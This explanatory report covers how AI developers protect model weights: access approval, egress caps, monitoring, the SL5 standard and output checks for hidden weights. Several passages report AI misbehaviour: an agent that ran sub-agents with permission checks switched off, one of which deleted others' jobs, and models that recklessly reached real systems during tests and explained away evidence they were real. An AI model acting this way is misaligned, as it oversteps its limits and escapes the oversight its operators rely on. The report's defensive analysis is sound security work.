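Two-party authorisation controls access for people who need the weights. At Anthropic, an employee requesting access must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. This means that one stolen account, or one dishonest or careless employee, is no longer enough to reach the weights. Anthropic's *Frontier model security*, a July 2023 post, discusses the control in more detail.

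The rule depends on the second person's attention. Anthropic has reported that its staff usually see the commands an AI coding agent wants to run before it runs them. The company judged this review weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task, probably because almost every command is harmless and people stop looking carefully. Requests for weights are rarer and more serious, so approvers may be more alert, but one who handles thirty routine requests a day will probably stop looking carefully too. It helps to keep requests few and to choose approvers who understand the work and are under no pressure to hurry.

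Two-party authorisation takes up two people's time instead of one's, and someone has to be available to approve requests when a server fails at three in the morning. Under Anthropic's definitions, everyone who can make a request that needs this approval counts as a sophisticated insider, so the control mainly constrains the group that ASL-3 does not promise to stop. It surely makes theft harder for them, but Anthropic does not claim that it makes theft hard enough.

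Nobody can approve every instance of an automated system loading the weights to answer customers, so the second person reviews the system's code instead. Anthropic requires additional reviews of some changes to the code repositories that hold weights and security systems, has engineers sign their changes cryptographically, and assigns the critical parts to named teams. Claude helps with the routine reviews, which saves time but makes the code's security depend partly on a model's judgement.

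### Slowing the file down

An egress limit works because model weights are far larger than most secrets. It guards against an intruder who has already defeated the earlier controls and found the file.

Suppose the file is two terabytes, which is 16 trillion bits. The transfer time is the number of bits divided by the connection speed. The table also shows the chance that defenders would discover the transfer before it finished if they had a 10% chance of noticing it each day. All the figures are illustrative, and Anthropic has not published its actual cap.

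| Speed of the connection | Time to move 2 terabytes | Chance of discovery in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 0.2% |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 2% |
| 100 megabits a second | 1.9 days | 18% |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 86% |

With a thousandfold cut in speed, a theft that could finish during a lunch break would instead have to go unnoticed for more than two working weeks. Defenders in the bottom row are no more skilled than those in the top row, but they have more time to detect the theft. If nobody is watching, the chance of discovery is zero in every row and the cap only delays the loss. File size can change, so a developer should set the cap with a generous margin.

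The method is practical because a model's ordinary output is tiny compared with its weights. A 500-word answer is about three kilobytes, so a connection of 10 megabits a second could carry roughly 400 such answers every second, ignoring overheads. Big services need more bandwidth, and images need far more, so one cap will not suit every system. Still, a developer can sell a great deal of text over a connection so slow that copying the weights would take weeks.

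Researchers find this harder because they move datasets, logs and saved versions of models as part of their normal work. The developer also has to send each new model to the data centres that will run it. At 10 megabits a second each delivery would take 18.5 days, so the developer needs some fast routes, each with its own approval and monitoring. One of the tasks Anthropic set itself in May 2025 was to reduce the exceptions to its controls.

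At that time Anthropic described its egress limits as preliminary and expected them to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult, which implies that they were not yet that low. Setting the limits had already been useful, because Anthropic first had to find out what data was leaving its network and why. By August 2026 it had also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. This stops any connection that nobody has allowed, whereas a speed limit alone would only slow it down.

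### Noticing in time

Central monitoring collects records from laptops, servers and cloud accounts in one place, where software looks for unusual patterns. It guards against intrusions that look innocent on any one system. A late-night login, a new permission or a large read from storage means little alone, but all three on the same account within an hour warrant investigation. Anthropic also uses honeypots, which are decoys that no employee has any reason to touch, so any contact with one is suspicious.

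Limiting access to the weights helps detect theft as well as prevent it, because it reduces false alarms, the usual problem with monitoring software. Suppose 2,000 employees each open the weights once a day and the software wrongly flags 1% of those occasions. The security team would have 20 false alarms a day to investigate and would soon be skimming them. If only 40 employees had access, the same software would produce about three false alarms a week, and the team could investigate each one properly.

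Monitoring reduces staff privacy, and the developer must pay for analysts and for the engineering needed to make every system produce usable records. That engineering is hard to finish. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, one of the places where a developer would most want complete records. An employee whose AI use the company was not logging gave an open-ended task to an AI agent. The agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many other jobs. The company found out because the jobs disappeared. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. No weights were involved, and controls added since then would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

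In its safety roadmap, updated in October 2026, Anthropic aims to have comprehensive central records of its critical development work by January 2027. AI would search these records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". Controls designed for people fit AI agents poorly, because agents can act thousands of times a day and nobody can run background checks on them. Anthropic acknowledged in April that it occasionally gave Claude Mythos Preview relatively sensitive internal access and that this raised the risk of exposing sensitive data.

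### Screening staff and suppliers

Screening is meant to keep untrustworthy people out before the other controls are needed. For staff, it usually means checking identity, work history and criminal record before hiring, with closer checks for those who will work near the weights. It can catch an applicant with a false identity or a record of theft. It helps much less against someone who joins honestly and later falls into debt or gets angry with a manager, so the developer also has to remove access promptly when people change jobs or leave. Even Anthropic's older ASL-2 standard required an insider-risk programme that tied access to job roles. Screening delays hiring and intrudes on private lives, and if done badly, it can exclude good researchers merely for having family abroad.

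Suppliers need similar attention, because a developer runs other companies' hardware and software. Anthropic buys hardware only from a list of vetted vendors. It scans the outside software libraries it uses and verifies digital signatures when it builds its own software, so a tampered component should fail the check. Engineers may therefore have to wait for a library to be reviewed, and they may be unable to buy the cheapest server if its vendor isn't on the list.

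People who work for suppliers can also be a threat. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform in April 2026 and obtained a key that let them use Anthropic's models. The contractors did not reach the weights, but a developer's own hiring checks would not have screened them.

Cloud companies are the hardest suppliers to screen, and a developer needs them unless it builds its own data centres. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* notes that Anthropic promises protection against corporate espionage teams under ASL-3, and argues that this must include any such teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which both supply Anthropic and compete with it. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders, access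 records and approval before anyone can reach a deployed model.

The critic's argument is sound as a reading of the promise, but it is harder to judge how large the gap is in practice. A cloud company that stole from a customer would endanger a business worth far more than one model, so theft by the company itself seems unlikely. That risk would deter a rogue employee less, and Anthropic's protection against one depends on controls that another company operates and outsiders cannot inspect.

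### How the controls depend on each other

Several of these controls lose most of their value if another one is missing.

| Control | What it depends on | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on storage location | An inventory of copies | The rule can cover only files that the developer knows to be weights |
| Two-party authorisation | Restrictions on storage location | The approval rule does not protect a copy kept somewhere else |
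| Hardware keys | Frequent re-authentication | The key protects the sign-in, and the session continues afterwards |
| Segmentation | Review of code changes | Ordinary engineering work can reopen a closed route |
| Egress limit | Central monitoring, and staff who can cut a connection | Extra time helps only if someone uses it |
| Central monitoring | Few people with access | Heavy legitimate use hides the unusual event |

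Controls can also share a weakness. If three controls each stop nine attempts in ten and their failures are unrelated, only one attempt in a thousand gets past all three. But hardware keys, device checks, hourly sign-ins and two-party approval may all rely on the system that manages staff accounts, and a fault there could weaken all of them at once. The share of attempts that succeed would then be much closer to one in ten. A developer should therefore protect the account system about as carefully as the weights, and require a second person's approval for changes to its rules.

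### Ordinary practice and its price

Most of these controls would be familiar at a well-run bank. Hardware keys, managed devices, segmentation, allowlisting, central monitoring and supplier checks protect payments and medical records just as they protect weights. The inventory and the storage restrictions are also ordinary methods, applied here to model weights. Anthropic describes even two-party authorisation as established practice at other security-conscious organisations.

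The egress limit is more specific to weights, as are interfaces that let people use the file without copying it. Neither would do much to protect a developer's training methods. As RAND explains in its later work on algorithmic insights, a developer can gather weights on secured servers, but insights are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen.

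Familiar controls still take many staff to apply everywhere. Anthropic expected ASL-3 to need 5–10% of its employees in security and closely related work, and in May 2025 it had 5.2%. Less than a year later, it decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training, and paused most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their normal work.

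The ten controls had been on Anthropic's published list since February, before the campaign began. Much of the campaign extended the same kinds of protection by removing access that people no longer needed and retiring old configurations. Anthropic now has a further list of improvements and aims to complete "a strong majority" of them by July 2027. In October it added physical security at data centres to that goal because it is building more of its own. Anthropic expects the work to get harder, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, because new computing capacity keeps arriving from providers whose security varies, and because stealing the weights becomes more attractive as the company closes off other ways of getting at its models' abilities.

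## What more would it take to stop a government or a senior insider?

Controls designed to stop criminals still leave a developer trusting many people and companies, including the maker of its chips, the cloud company that runs them, and the engineers who approve one another's requests for the weights. A government can target all of these at once, by recruiting an engineer, tampering with equipment before delivery, or breaking into a supplier. A senior engineer who turns against the company already has much of the access that a foreign agency would have to work for. The measures at SL4 and SL5 are meant to reduce the number of people and machines through which the weights could leak, and to limit the loss when one of them fails.

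*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public plan. Following RAND, it describes the attacker at the top of the scale as the equivalent of 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, who can spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation and use access that their state has built up over decades. In her 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart said she thought SL5, unlike the lower levels, needed industry and government to build the defences together. Reviews rated both Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*.

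### Protecting the weights while the model runs

Encryption protects model weights on a disk or in transit, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. During the calculation, anyone who controls the machine may be able to read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent that. In a paper on running models this way, Anthropic uses an industry definition of the term: the protection of data in use by computing inside an attested "Trusted Execution Environment".

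The chip sets aside an area of memory that the operating system and the machine's administrator cannot read. It also produces a signed record of its identity and the software it has loaded, a step called attestation. The developer checks this record and sends the key that unlocks the weights only if the chip is genuine and running approved software. The chip then decrypts the weights inside the protected area, runs the model there and encrypts the output before it leaves.

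This would reduce how far a developer has to trust its cloud provider's staff, which is hard to avoid at SL3. An engineer could also maintain the servers without being able to read what is on them. But somebody still has to hold the keys and approve the software, so the developer needs two-party authorisation for those jobs too.

Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft is working on confidential computing with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic. Most of this work covers models that are serving customers, although the computers that train models also handle weights. Current versions also rely on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one could expose the weights. Thiergart and colleagues report that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor for some of their protection, and that chip makers do not promise to stop physical attacks. For now, confidential computing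 is a better defence against a dishonest administrator than against a state that can physically access the hardware.

### The SL5 Standard

Thiergart and her co-authors belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that draws on engineers from leading developers, government security specialists and data-centre companies. They published version 0.1 of the standard in March 2026 and labelled it a preliminary draft. They thank OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO) and Anthropic's deputy CISO, among others, but caution that this does not imply endorsement. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, put the draft on the agenda of a July workshop on data-centre security, next to a RAND talk on SL3.

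The SL5 standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that American government agencies already use. An overlay takes entries from the catalogue, fills in the blanks and adds guidance. For example, the catalogue's entry on dual authorisation lets each organisation choose which actions need approval from two people. The overlay requires it for operations on protected models and their encryption keys, and one of the two people approving an operation on the weights must hold the highest internal clearance. Organisations that already follow the catalogue can quickly see what SL5 would change.

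The draft covers 43 controls in 10 of the catalogue's families.

| Family | Controls | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | 4 | Two people for sensitive operations, and quarantine for data from outside |
| Configuration management | 1 | Only approved software may run near the weights |
| Identification and authentication | 1 | AI chips prove their identity before exchanging data |
| Physical and environmental protection | 3 | Escorts, double-door entrances and shielding against leaked signals |
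| Program management | 1 | A team that looks for insider threats |
| Personnel security | 3 | Five levels of vetting, with matching obligations |
| System and services acquisition | 5 | Security features written into contracts for chips |
| Supply chain risk management | 9 | Checks on suppliers, and inspection for tampering and counterfeits |
| System and communications protection | 11 | Isolated networks, encryption and a cap on outgoing data |
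| System and information integrity | 5 | Checks on firmware, code and incoming data |

This list is deliberately partial. SL5 would also need most of the controls in existing high-security standards, which later versions are meant to map. The list starts with measures that take years to prepare, such as shielding a data centre, agreeing security features with a chip maker before the design is final, and vetting a workforce. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

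The design centres on a network with no connection to the outside world. The network can link several sites, as long as traffic between them passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one device does not expose the traffic. It contains smaller zones called Weight Enclaves, which hold the weights and the systems that must read them directly. Each enclave must fit in one building. Engineers cannot write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because all code needs testing and a cryptographic signature before it runs there.

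Hardware also caps how fast data can leave an enclave. The egress limit at SL3 gives the security team time to notice a theft, but the hardware cap has to work even if nobody notices. To make the theft of a two-terabyte file take at least three years, a developer would have to cap the connection at about 170 kilobits a second, which allows around seven 500-word answers every second. That would be enough for a research group but not for a service with millions of users. Anything too big for the connection would have to travel on encrypted drives, which might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

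The buildings follow the American rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, normally without windows. Shielding stops the equipment's electrical signals from escaping, and nobody may bring in a wireless device.

Most of the biological concern in 2026 is about models that companies sell to the public, and the standard does not fit those well. Its main example is a developer close to automating AI research, which would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling it. RAND's 2024 report instead assumed that models must be available online, and noted that this limits how far a company can isolate them. Thiergart listed as an open question whether a developer could keep serving answers at all under SL5. The standard would suit a model that a developer judged too dangerous to sell. It could also protect an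 ordinary product before release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that this period lasted at least six weeks for Claude Mythos Preview. Much of that protection would end once the developer copied the weights to servers connected to the internet.

### Cleared staff and help from governments

The standard sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels. All staff fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one the American government uses for security clearances, and the company screens them again every 13 to 18 months, more often at the higher levels. People at the third level have to report foreign contacts. Those at the fourth must also give notice of travel, and those at the fifth accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company. Only people at the fifth level may enter the protected areas without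 an escort, and two of them must always be present. These rules apply to the engineers whom Anthropic's ASL-3 leaves out.

A private company can ask these questions but has limited means of checking the answers. It cannot search intelligence files for an applicant's name, and state privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely it can monitor staff. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5. Government vetting creates other problems. In her talk, Thiergart called American clearance procedures too slow for the AI industry and pointed out that a very large share of the industry's technical staff are not American citizens. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes that government agencies design a new screening process for AI staff, and cites the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent.

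Governments could also share what they know about attackers. An intelligence agency may know things a developer can't see from its own systems, such as that a foreign service is planning an operation or that the same group has just broken into another company. Nevo wants American agencies to collect such intelligence for developers and to speed up security clearances for the few employees who would receive it.

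Testing the defences may need government help too. Gekker and colleagues write that no commercial service can fully imitate the most capable states. Nevo suggests that the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA hold quarterly exercises, attacking important AI systems with methods that private testers lack and then requiring rapid repairs. Several of his proposals would give intelligence agencies deep access to private companies, which some developers and many of their foreign customers would surely dislike.

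### Two research proposals

Gekker and colleagues describe a secure weight module, a device that would store a model's weights and do all the model's computation inside a tamper-resistant case. It would accept questions and return answers, but have no command for reading the weights. Banks already protect encryption keys in a similar way. The module would have no operating system to attack, and it could erase its contents if somebody tried to open it. A senior engineer could use the model every day without being able to copy it from the device.

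Building a tamper-resistant module is much harder than protecting a key, because the case has to contain something close to a full AI chip. Firms in the field estimate that tamper resistance against states will take 18 months to four years to develop, and the complete module is probably several years from production. Gekker and colleagues suggest that designers aim to slow the model by less than 10%. Even a perfect module would not stop distillation. It also would not protect the copies that exist during training, since this design only runs finished models.

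The other proposal, from Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, is to have a separate, trusted machine check the answers sent to customers for signs of hidden weights. An intruder who controls the server producing those answers might hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking text, and the developer cannot simply block the answers because customers are paying for them.

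The method relies on a model's random choices being reproducible. A model calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and a random number determines which one it picks. The server generates these random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so a checking machine with the same model, question and seed can work out which fragments an honest server would have picked. A server that was hiding data would have to pick different ones.

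The match is never perfect because chips round their calculations in slightly different ways, so the checker estimates how likely each fragment would be if the server were running as claimed and flags the very unlikely ones. The checker processes a finished answer all at once, which is typically three to ten times as fast as writing it. Cryptographic proofs would give a stronger guarantee, but they take hundreds or thousands of seconds per fragment even for models of LLaMA-2's size.

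Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, it cut the information an intruder could hide to less than 0.5%, which would make a theft at least 200 times slower. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model from a busy service would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

That is a large gain for a modest cost, but the paper is inconsistent about false alarms, giving a rate below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the list of contributions. A million checks could produce up to 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and about 100 at the second, which could decide whether a security team finds the system usable. The models tested were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The checking machine needs its own copy of the weights, which the developer must also protect, and the method covers only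 one of the many ways weights could leave. Rinberg and colleagues present it as a step from SL3 towards SL4, to be used with other defences.

### When the attacker has capable AI

When RAND graded attackers in 2024, their skill came mainly from people, but AI has since begun to supply some of it. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, reports that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a test of finding and exploiting security flaws without human help. A version of OpenAI's GPT 5.5 solved a complex simulated network built by the UK AI Security Institute.

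These were tests, whereas a real developer has staff who respond to an attack. But a criminal group that can rent or steal a model that does the work of skilled hackers may be able to run operations that only a state could have managed in 2024. Because a security level depends on the attackers it would stop, a developer that changed nothing could fall from SL3 to SL2 as attackers improved. This weakens the case that a fixed list of SL3 measures is enough for a model that helps only novices.

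Defenders can also use AI. Anthropic uses its own models to look for weaknesses in the isolated environments where it trains and tests them. Gekker and colleagues think AI could make formal verification, in which programmers prove mathematically that software has a given property, cheap enough for much wider use. But Nevo expects attackers to benefit sooner, because a defender has to evaluate a new tool, get it approved and introduce it across the organisation, while an attacker can try it the same day.

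Hardware limits and physical barriers should hold up better than other controls as AI models improve at hacking. A better model may find more software flaws and write more convincing fake emails, but it cannot send data through a connection faster than the hardware allows or get past a locked door without a person's help. Even a developer worried only about criminals therefore has reason to adopt some SL5 measures early, especially hardware caps on outgoing data.

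### AI agents as possible insiders

Developers now let AI agents write code, run experiments and change internal systems. An agent doing this work has the same access as an employee to some of the company's systems. It might misuse that access because an outsider has manipulated it, or because training has given it aims its developer did not intend. It might also cause harm by trying too hard to finish an ordinary task.

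The last possibility has already occurred outside a developer's own network. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during security tests. An outside evaluator's environment had internet access by mistake, and the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's early findings suggest that the models pursued the task recklessly and tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. No weights were involved, and the models did not have to break out. Still, Anthropic concluded that it now has to guard against its own models hacking their way out of its systems as well as against theft.

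Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers assess AI agents and human insiders in the same way, by their means, motive and opportunity. Evidence about an employee's motive comes from vetting and past security violations. For an agent, it comes from records of earlier misbehaviour, tests that offer a chance to misbehave, and research into what happens inside the model. This evidence is still weak for agents, so developers have to rely more on limiting what agents have the opportunity to do. Gekker and colleagues suggest giving each agent a temporary identity that has only the permissions its task requires.

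Two-party authorisation doesn't transfer easily from people to AI agents. It works for people because two employees usually know different things and make different mistakes. Two agents trained on similar data may overlook the same problem or fall for the same trick, so having one approve the other's requests adds much less security. Sending every request to a person would bring back the problem of approvers who stop looking carefully. Gekker and colleagues favour human review where the stakes are high, and hardware limits or mathematically proven restrictions where possible.

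Anthropic's cyber tests now include a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to leave its environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The SL5 Standard keeps experiments run by AI in confined environments outside the Weight Enclaves. It has no measures specifically for a model that works against its developer, though the authors expect to add some. Many of the existing measures would help anyway. For example, a cap on outgoing data works the same way whether a spy or a model is trying to send it.

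### Can any defence hold against a determined state?

Many security specialists doubt that a developer can stop a government from stealing model weights. The developer has to protect the weights for years while using them every day, and the attacker needs to succeed only once. SecurityWeek quotes RAND's 2024 judgement that protecting models that interact with the internet from the most capable attackers was "currently not feasible", and reports that some of the necessary measures could take five years. Experienced sceptics add that when a company learns what real protection against a state would involve, it tends to adopt something weaker and treat it as equivalent.

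The SL5 Standard is open to that criticism because it lets a company's own security chief certify that a building meets the rules, whereas an intelligence facility would need the government's approval. Thiergart and colleagues list this among their unresolved questions, along with whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content in training data and whether long-distance connections can be secured against states.

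Most supporters of SL5 do not promise a perfect defence. Thiergart said in her talk that no system could contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely, but she argued that strong containment would give people more time. She also argued that developers could at least make attacks far more expensive. Few states can mount a billion-dollar operation, so defences that fail against the strongest states could still keep out the others. This would help reduce biological risk, because there would be fewer governments from which a stolen copy could spread.

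Slowing the theft of a model does more to protect its commercial value than to prevent its misuse in biology. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a very slow theft may not matter, because the model could be out of date by the time the thief has all of it. An outdated model has less commercial value, but one that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen in 2026 could still do so in 2029, even if newer models were far better. Delay reduces this danger only if societies use the time to improve their defences against outbreaks.

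If the weights are well protected, a state may also look for other things to steal, such as the developer's methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways attackers could obtain these methods, and warns that a developer losing them could in some cases make dangerous capabilities easier to reach. But stolen methods would be harder to use than stolen weights, because the state, or anyone who later stole the methods from it, would still have to gather data and pay for training.

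Governments could try to deter theft as well as block it. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national deterrence strategy as the most important measure, ahead of any technical one. The American government would decide in advance how to respond to the theft of weights, perhaps with sanctions, and would make enough of the plan public to influence a foreign government's decisions. The threat works only if officials are willing to name the culprit and the victim notices the theft, which is far from certain.

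### The price, and who would pay it

Nevo wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of a leading AI system and defend it against the most capable states. He estimated that building full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. He wants the American government to test the technology in small pilot facilities first, then own the full-scale centres and run them with private partners, as it does its national laboratories.

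He argues for public money because a developer bears only part of the harm if someone steals its model, and falls behind its competitors if it alone spends heavily on security. The argument is especially strong for biological weapons, because most victims of an outbreak would have no connection to the company. But public funding would not remove the other drawbacks. Thiergart thought that dividing information as strictly as intelligence agencies do would reduce AI companies' productivity more than they could tolerate, and that few leading engineers would agree to move to a remote data centre. The ban on interactive coding inside enclaves would slow researchers who are used to changing a program and seeing the result within seconds.

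Nevo and the SL5 Task Force both reply that developers should prepare the measures now and decide later whether to use them. Nevo argues that having this option does not in itself slow AI development. That is mostly right for daily research, since nobody has to work under SL5 rules until a company adopts them. The argument is less convincing for money, because buildings and chips are a large part of the expense and somebody has to pay for them before anyone knows whether they will be needed.

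Having the option also does not ensure that a company will use it in time. The task force allows six months to switch SL5 on even when everything is ready, and a state could steal the weights while the company was still deciding. Competitive pressure will be strongest when a new model has just shown unusual abilities, which is also when the decision would matter most. A developer could reduce this problem by committing in advance to switch at a specific test result, and by training any model likely to reach that result inside the protected network from the start.

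## How does the security of today's leading developers compare?

On the best public evidence, OpenAI and Anthropic are at about SL3 or slightly below it, which is roughly enough to stop organised criminals but not a determined government. Other developers have published so little about their security that ranking them would be guesswork. Comparing developers mostly means comparing Anthropic's account of its own controls with other companies' promises.

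### Control by control

In the table below, baseline practice means what a competent technology company does to protect valuable data, which is about SL2. The enhanced tier is mostly Anthropic's ASL-3, because no other developer has described its protection for biologically dangerous models in as much detail. OpenAI comes closest. *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, its June 2024 post, describes requiring several people to approve access to the weights of sensitive models and blocking traffic from research systems to any destination not on an approved list. The column for SL4 and SL5 draws mainly on the draft SL5 Standard, because nobody has published an equally detailed plan for SL4.

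"Disclosed" means only that a developer reports having the control, not that anyone outside has checked it.

| Control | Baseline practice | Enhanced tier for biologically dangerous models | What SL4 or SL5 would need | Public evidence for the enhanced tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where copies may be kept | Company storage with ordinary permissions | Cloud rules that block storage outside an approved perimeter | Weights only inside sealed enclaves, each in one building | Anthropic: disclosed. Others: unknown |
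| Signing in | A password and a second factor | Hardware keys, approved devices, hourly re-authentication for privileged accounts | AI chips must prove their identity as well | Anthropic: disclosed. Google: keys for all staff disclosed in 2018 |
| Approving access | A manager grants lasting access | Two people approve each request, and the permission expires | Two people for encryption keys too, and the highest clearance for one approver of operations on weights | Anthropic: disclosed. OpenAI: multi-party approval disclosed in 2024 |
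| Software | Antivirus programs | An allowlist | Only tested and signed code near the weights, with no interactive coding | Anthropic: disclosed. Others: unknown |
| Outgoing data | Firewalls and alerts | Egress limits, and blocking of unapproved destinations | Checks for weights hidden in answers (towards SL4), a cap built into hardware (SL5) | Anthropic and OpenAI: disclosed. The actual limits: unknown |
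| Weights in use | Encryption in storage and in transit only | Much the same, with confidential computing in development | Confidential computing, or a tamper-resistant module | Progress of the work: unknown |
| Monitoring | Separate logs, read after an incident | Central records with automatic alerts | A dedicated team that looks for insider threats | Anthropic: disclosed, with complete records promised for January 2027. OpenAI: disclosed in outline |
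| Staff | Checks before hiring | Access tied to job role, and an insider-risk programme | Five levels of vetting, repeated every 13 to 18 months or more often | Anthropic and OpenAI: programmes disclosed. Depth of vetting: unknown |
| Suppliers | Contract terms | Approved vendors, signed software, equivalent controls at cloud partners | Inspection for tampering, and security features written into chip contracts | Anthropic: disclosed. How well partners comply: unknown |

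The enhanced tier and SL5 often use the same controls but differ in who can override them. Someone with enough authority, or with a stolen account that has it, can raise an egress limit set in software but not one built into hardware. Two-party approval appears in both columns, but only the SL5 draft describes in much detail how closely the company should vet the two people.

### The reviews reported in December 2026

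The *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. In a story that The Jerusalem Post published as *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, Reuters repeated the finding but could not verify it.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, quotes two former American officials who criticised the companies. Brianna Rosen, who worked at the White House National Security Council and has studied both companies' security practices, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", far below what they would need against a capable state such as China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between how the companies describe the risks of AI and what they spend on security.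 *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) also quotes her as saying that they "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

Neuberger's criticism is hard to test without spending figures. Anthropic was barely within its own target for security staff in May 2025, which gives the criticism some support, but it moved engineers to security and related work in 2026, which weakens it. Rosen wants the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their supply chains and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. She also wants the government to share classified threat assessments with them. She accepts that these steps could slow model development.

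Anthropic disputed how the newspaper characterised the assessments and said RAND had conducted them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a fair objection to any precise rating, because an outsider cannot see whether a firewall rule is in force or how many exceptions a manager has signed. A rating could therefore be too high or too low. Neither RAND nor the companies appear to have published the reviews, so readers cannot tell what evidence the reviewers had.

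The rating is nevertheless about what Anthropic's own documents suggest. Because ASL-3 leaves out some of the insiders whom SL3 covers, a company that met ASL-3 perfectly would still fall somewhat short of SL3. OpenAI has published no comparable list of the attackers it does not claim to stop, so there is less to check its reported rating against. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, by attacksurfaceai, had earlier estimated that leading AI companies were broadly equivalent to SL3, which is slightly higher than the new rating.

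Also on 4 December, the *New York Times*, citing American officials, reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaching several American government agencies with an AI-powered tool, and had reached sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. Reuters could not verify this report either, and China has historically denied such allegations. If the report is right, the companies deserve slightly less criticism, because even agencies with cleared staff, secret intelligence about their attackers and decades of practice could not keep these hackers out. A company founded in the past dozen years was unlikely to do so by spending somewhat more. The report would also make the danger to the companies more immediate.

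### Attackers whom Anthropic does not claim to stop

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* summarises the appendix on weight security in the company's risk report for February to July 2026. Anthropic designed ASL-3 to resist cybercriminals, hacktivists (people who hack for a political cause) and corporate espionage. It explicitly left out of scope sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use novel chains of zero-day exploits, which are attacks on software flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed. Anthropic acknowledged that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the bar for resisting these attackers.

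Anthropic's out-of-scope statement names the attackers it does not claim to stop. Faisal presents this as an admission that Anthropic's security is not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, but whether it is good enough depends on how much harm those attackers would do with the model. A state-sponsored group that uses known flaws and ordinary stolen passwords is on neither the in-scope nor the out-of-scope list, although RAND would place many such operations at SL4.

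Anthropic's remark about the rest of the industry is weaker evidence than its remark about itself, because it can only infer its competitors' defences. Anthropic also has an interest in believing the remark. But the remark is consistent with Rosen's assessment of OpenAI and with RAND's 2024 judgement that nobody could yet reach SL5, and no developer has publicly contradicted it by announcing that it has reached SL4.

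### The other developers

Anthropic publishes enough about its security for outsiders to identify weaknesses. The August report gives sampling rates for the monitors that check how staff and AI agents use its models internally. One monitor checks every response from the most common agent tools. Another, which is also given the instructions, checks only 0.2% of one broad class of traffic, and the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all occurred in that class. These monitors do not protect the weights directly, but they would help Anthropic notice an agent misusing its access.

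The same report describes an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that Anthropic does not plan to release. thezvi thinks it is probably the best model in the world. If so, Anthropic's most valuable weights are those of a model no customer can use, and the public safeguards on Claude are not evidence of how well those weights are protected.

OpenAI has disclosed less, and mostly in general terms. Its August 2025 system card for GPT-5 lists access control, hardened infrastructure, egress controls, monitoring and an insider-risk programme, but does not specify how strict any of them are. According to an OpenAI post, its research systems already allowed outgoing traffic only to approved destinations in 2024. Anthropic did not report blocking outbound traffic from its clusters by default until August 2026. The two statements may not cover equivalent systems, but they are a reason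 not to assume that the company that publishes more is better defended.

Two known break-ins at OpenAI are weak evidence of how secure its model weights are. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into its internal messaging system and obtained information about its technology (attacksurfaceai). *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reports another break-in in September 2026, but it was part of a bug-hunting programme meant to let friendly hackers find flaws before hostile ones do. There is no public sign that either break-in exposed weights.

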